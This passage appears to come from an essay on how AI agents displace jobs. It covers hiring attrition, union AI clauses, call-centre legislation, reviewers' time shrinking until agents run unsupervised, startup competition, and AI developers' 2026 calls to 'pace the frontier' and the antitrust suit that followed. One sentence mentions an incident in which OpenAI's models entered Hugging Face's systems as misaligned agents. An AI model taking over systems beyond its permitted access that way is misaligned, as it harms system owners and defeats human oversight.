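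The Stanford researchers describe their results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the gap. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard, also cited by Esposito and Zhang, found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after workplaces adopted AI, and ruled out effects larger than 2%.

Slower hiring of young people meets the least resistance of any form of attrition, because people who were never hired have no job to defend and no vote in the union. Punongbayan warns that if AI takes over the simple tasks on which recruits learn, an industry may demand experienced workers while weakening its ability to train them. Experienced workers are also best able to check an agent's output, so an employer that stops training them may eventually drop human review because it can't find reviewers.

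### Contracts and bills that keep a person in the job

Unions have started to negotiate over AI, and the contract wording determines whether employers can still cut jobs through attrition. The teachers' union AFT (2026) lists, among other contract gains, an agreement at Eastern Illinois University that forbids eliminating union-represented positions through layoffs as a direct result of generative AI. The agreement would apparently still allow the university to leave a post empty when the person holding it retires.

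A bookshop in Washington, D.C. accepted a stricter clause. According to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*, AI may enhance employees' work but can't replace or displace human labour. The clause could be read to protect vacant posts too. The contract lasts three years and covers seven people.

Larger employers have conceded less. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes the healthcare company's agreement with an alliance of unions to include workers' views in its decisions about AI, which is weaker than giving them a veto. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that two unions have proposed AI clauses in contract talks and that employers have resisted, as an arbitration ruling showed.

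Legislation could protect far more people than these contracts do. In 2026, California's governor signed several bills that CWA, a communications workers' union, had backed as protection against surveillance and replacement by AI. Two U.S. senators introduced the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* in July 2025. It would require businesses to tell customers when an AI system is handling their call and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request, according to National Law Review. Employers that move call centres abroad would lose eligibility for new federal awards, according to Senator Gallego's office. The bill went to a Senate committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

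If callers had a legal right to speak to a human, an AI agent could still answer every call first. The number of jobs the law preserved would depend on how many callers asked to be transferred. If a tenth did, a company might need a tenth of its old staff, or somewhat more if those callers had the hardest problems. The law would keep attrition from shrinking the workforce below that level, however good the agents became.

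### When the worker switches the agent on

Attrition matters less where the worker is also the agent's user. A programmer who turns on auto-approve hands over the tedious part of the job and, at least for now, keeps the job, so nobody has to wait for a resisting worker to leave. Elevator operators had no such choice, because they lost their wages when the landlord bought the machine.

People who combine both roles can also act quickly on what they learn. Gupta and colleagues studied 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. After ChatGPT's release, employment at a startup whose tasks were all exposed to generative AI would have fallen by 8%, with the effect appearing within two quarters. The average startup had 31% of its tasks exposed, which implies a fall of about 2.5%. Reductions were largest at startups whose founders had coding experience or a computer science background.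 These founders can try the tool, judge its output and decide not to keep a post without having to persuade anyone else.

The startups shrank mainly because people left or lost their jobs, whereas earlier research that Gupta and colleagues cite found that public companies mainly reduced hiring. Waiting for attrition may be largely limited to organisations big enough to have a steady flow of departures and staff who can object.

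Workers who control an agent can also prolong its supervision. An employee who expects to be dismissed once the agent can run alone has a reason to keep requiring their approval for its work and to emphasise its every mistake. A self-employed bookkeeper has no such reason, because they keep all the time the agent saves.

Attrition can reduce supervision even when nobody opposes the agent, because it leaves less time for review. Suppose ten people each spend two hours a day checking agents' work. If four leave and the employer doesn't replace them, the other six each need three hours and twenty minutes to do the same checking, and they will probably start to skim. In the review inequality, r rises because their time is scarcer, and d, the share of errors they catch, falls because they read hurriedly. Agents can then gradually come to run unattended without anyone having decided to allow it.

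### Rivals without the old constraint

A competitive shock puts pressure on employers rather than workers. Established firms have to adopt a cheaper rival's methods or lose their customers, as London's trading floor lost Bund futures to Frankfurt's electronic exchange.

Competition can push firms to adopt AI agents without pushing them to end human supervision. Suppose an invoice costs $10 to process by hand, $4 if an agent does the work and a clerk approves it, and $1 if the agent works alone. A firm that processes invoices by hand will lose customers to either kind of rival, but it can match the $4 rival by buying an agent and keeping the clerk. Only the $1 rival puts pressure on the firm to let agents work unsupervised, and that rival's advantage over firms with supervised agents is $3 per invoice.

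Whether $3 is enough depends on the number and cost of the errors. If dropping the clerk lets through one extra mistake per 100 invoices, and each costs the customer $500, the mistakes add an average of $5 per invoice to the customer's costs. A customer who knows this will stay with the supervised firm, but one who never traces the mistakes to the supplier will switch to the cheaper one.

New firms can get agents cheaply. Gupta and colleagues note that small firms have historically adopted new technologies late because they lacked capital and economies of scale. They add that pay-per-use pricing lets a startup use generative AI with little money up front. Falling AI prices strengthen this advantage, although established firms also pay less.

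### New firms in exposed industries

Several studies find that more businesses have started in the fields where generative AI is most useful. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) measured American industries' exposure to AI by how often people used Anthropic's Claude for the tasks done in them. After ChatGPT's release, startup formation rose 20% more in highly exposed industries than in less exposed ones. Marchesi and Tang, cited by Esposito and Zhang, measured how much AI can help with founding a firm, and estimated that startup formation rose by more than 10% in the industries where it helps most. Gupta and colleagues found a smaller rise of 6%, but they studied the kind of startups that seek venture capital.

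The new firms are small. Bena and colleagues report that startups in exposed industries had about 25% fewer employees than they would otherwise have had, although there were enough of these startups to raise total employment in new firms by 7%. *AI as Cofounder* finds that small firms account for the whole increase in new firms in China, and that fewer large firms opened.

A competitive shock would begin with more startups, but these studies don't establish that one has begun. They count firms without measuring how many customers those firms have won. Many of the new firms also don't compete directly with established companies, since Bena and colleagues find that a growing share sell new AI products and services instead of just automating old operations. The startups they examined most closely date from 2020 to 2024, before agents could do much of what they do now. A founder who uses a chatbot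 all day can also keep a firm small without any agent working unattended.

So far, new firms have not noticeably changed total employment. Gupta and colleagues found that jobs in new startups roughly offset the losses in existing ones. Esposito and Zhang found that newly opened workplaces added no more jobs in exposed industries than elsewhere. But employment is a weak test of competition, because a firm that replaces workers with agents could take half a market while hiring hardly anyone, so sales figures would be more informative.

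New firms took a long time to outgrow old ones in the computer era. Esposito and Zhang calculate that American firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later held 42% of payroll jobs by 1998. Computers don't explain all of that share, because new firms would have replaced some old ones anyway. In the industries most exposed to automation, established firms lost ground within about four years. The offsetting growth of newer firms came later, and the statistical evidence for it is much less certain. An agent company could grow faster because it needs fewer staff and buildings, but it still has to find customers and earn their trust.

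### Established companies under little pressure

Large companies that use agents talk more about the difficulty of profiting from them than about fear of a rival. For *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, Lazzaro (2026) interviewed four companies that ranked high in a Fortune survey of companies using AI. Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting agents before deciding that it learned little from the number. Salesforce, a software company, "chased too much all at once", according to one of its executives, and went from hundreds of agents to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits.

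The mining company Freeport-McMoRan was more selective and got better results. Its agents spent six months processing about $500 million of invoices for one line of products, where the price depends on the by-products in each load. The company reports significant savings and plans to extend the system to other products. Savings like these don't require agents to work unattended, since a clerk can approve an agent's calculations.

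These four companies are enthusiasts, and two of them, Salesforce and Adobe, build agents into the products they sell. The typical company is probably further behind. In a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which Lazzaro cites, 74% of leaders expected companies to redesign nearly half of their business processes around agents within four years, but only 16% said they were prepared. A firm can stay unprepared for years if its competitors are equally unprepared. A single competitor whose prices it can't match would give it a reason to change, but the available evidence doesn't show that any such competitor has forced an industry to stop supervising its agents.

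### Competition among AI developers

Competition among AI developers is far more visible than competition among the firms that use their agents, but it mostly determines how soon agents become able to do a job. Competition among the firms using them determines how soon employers let agents do that job alone.

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for the race between AI developers to slow down. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the incident in which OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems had shown how a group of misaligned agents might behave. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards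 and limits to the pace, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step at once. Training would continue, but with enough time to make each model safe.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised similar access for evaluators, in a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed.

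Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies, as Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports. They argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly are breaking antitrust law, because subscribers get less for their money. Huamani (2026), in a fuller version of the story, explains that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. But in July, senior staff at several AI companies signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone, which the plaintiffs cite as evidence.

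Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the American government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. A law that set the pace would avoid the problem, since companies obeying it would not be making a private agreement. Amodei has since moved toward legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines his follow-up, which proposes principles for such laws, including a speed limit on AI self-improvement.

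A slowdown among developers would delay the feasibility date, so it would not necessarily lengthen the automation lag. Suppose agents would otherwise become good enough for a job in 2028 and employers would let them do it alone in 2031, a lag of three years. If developers take an extra year, the feasibility date moves to 2029. The lag stays at three years if employers also give permission a year later, and falls to two if they use the extra year to prepare and still give permission in 2031.

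Despite the calls for restraint, developers also loosened supervision of the agents they already sold. In the three months after Amodei's essay, Anthropic extended auto mode to most of its apps, and OpenAI brought Dots to its $20 plan. Developers compete for customers through such features as well as better models. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argues that a costly race for the most capable model may not be the best way to sell AI. If developers competed less on capability, they might compete more on convenience, for example by offering agents that ask for fewer approvals.
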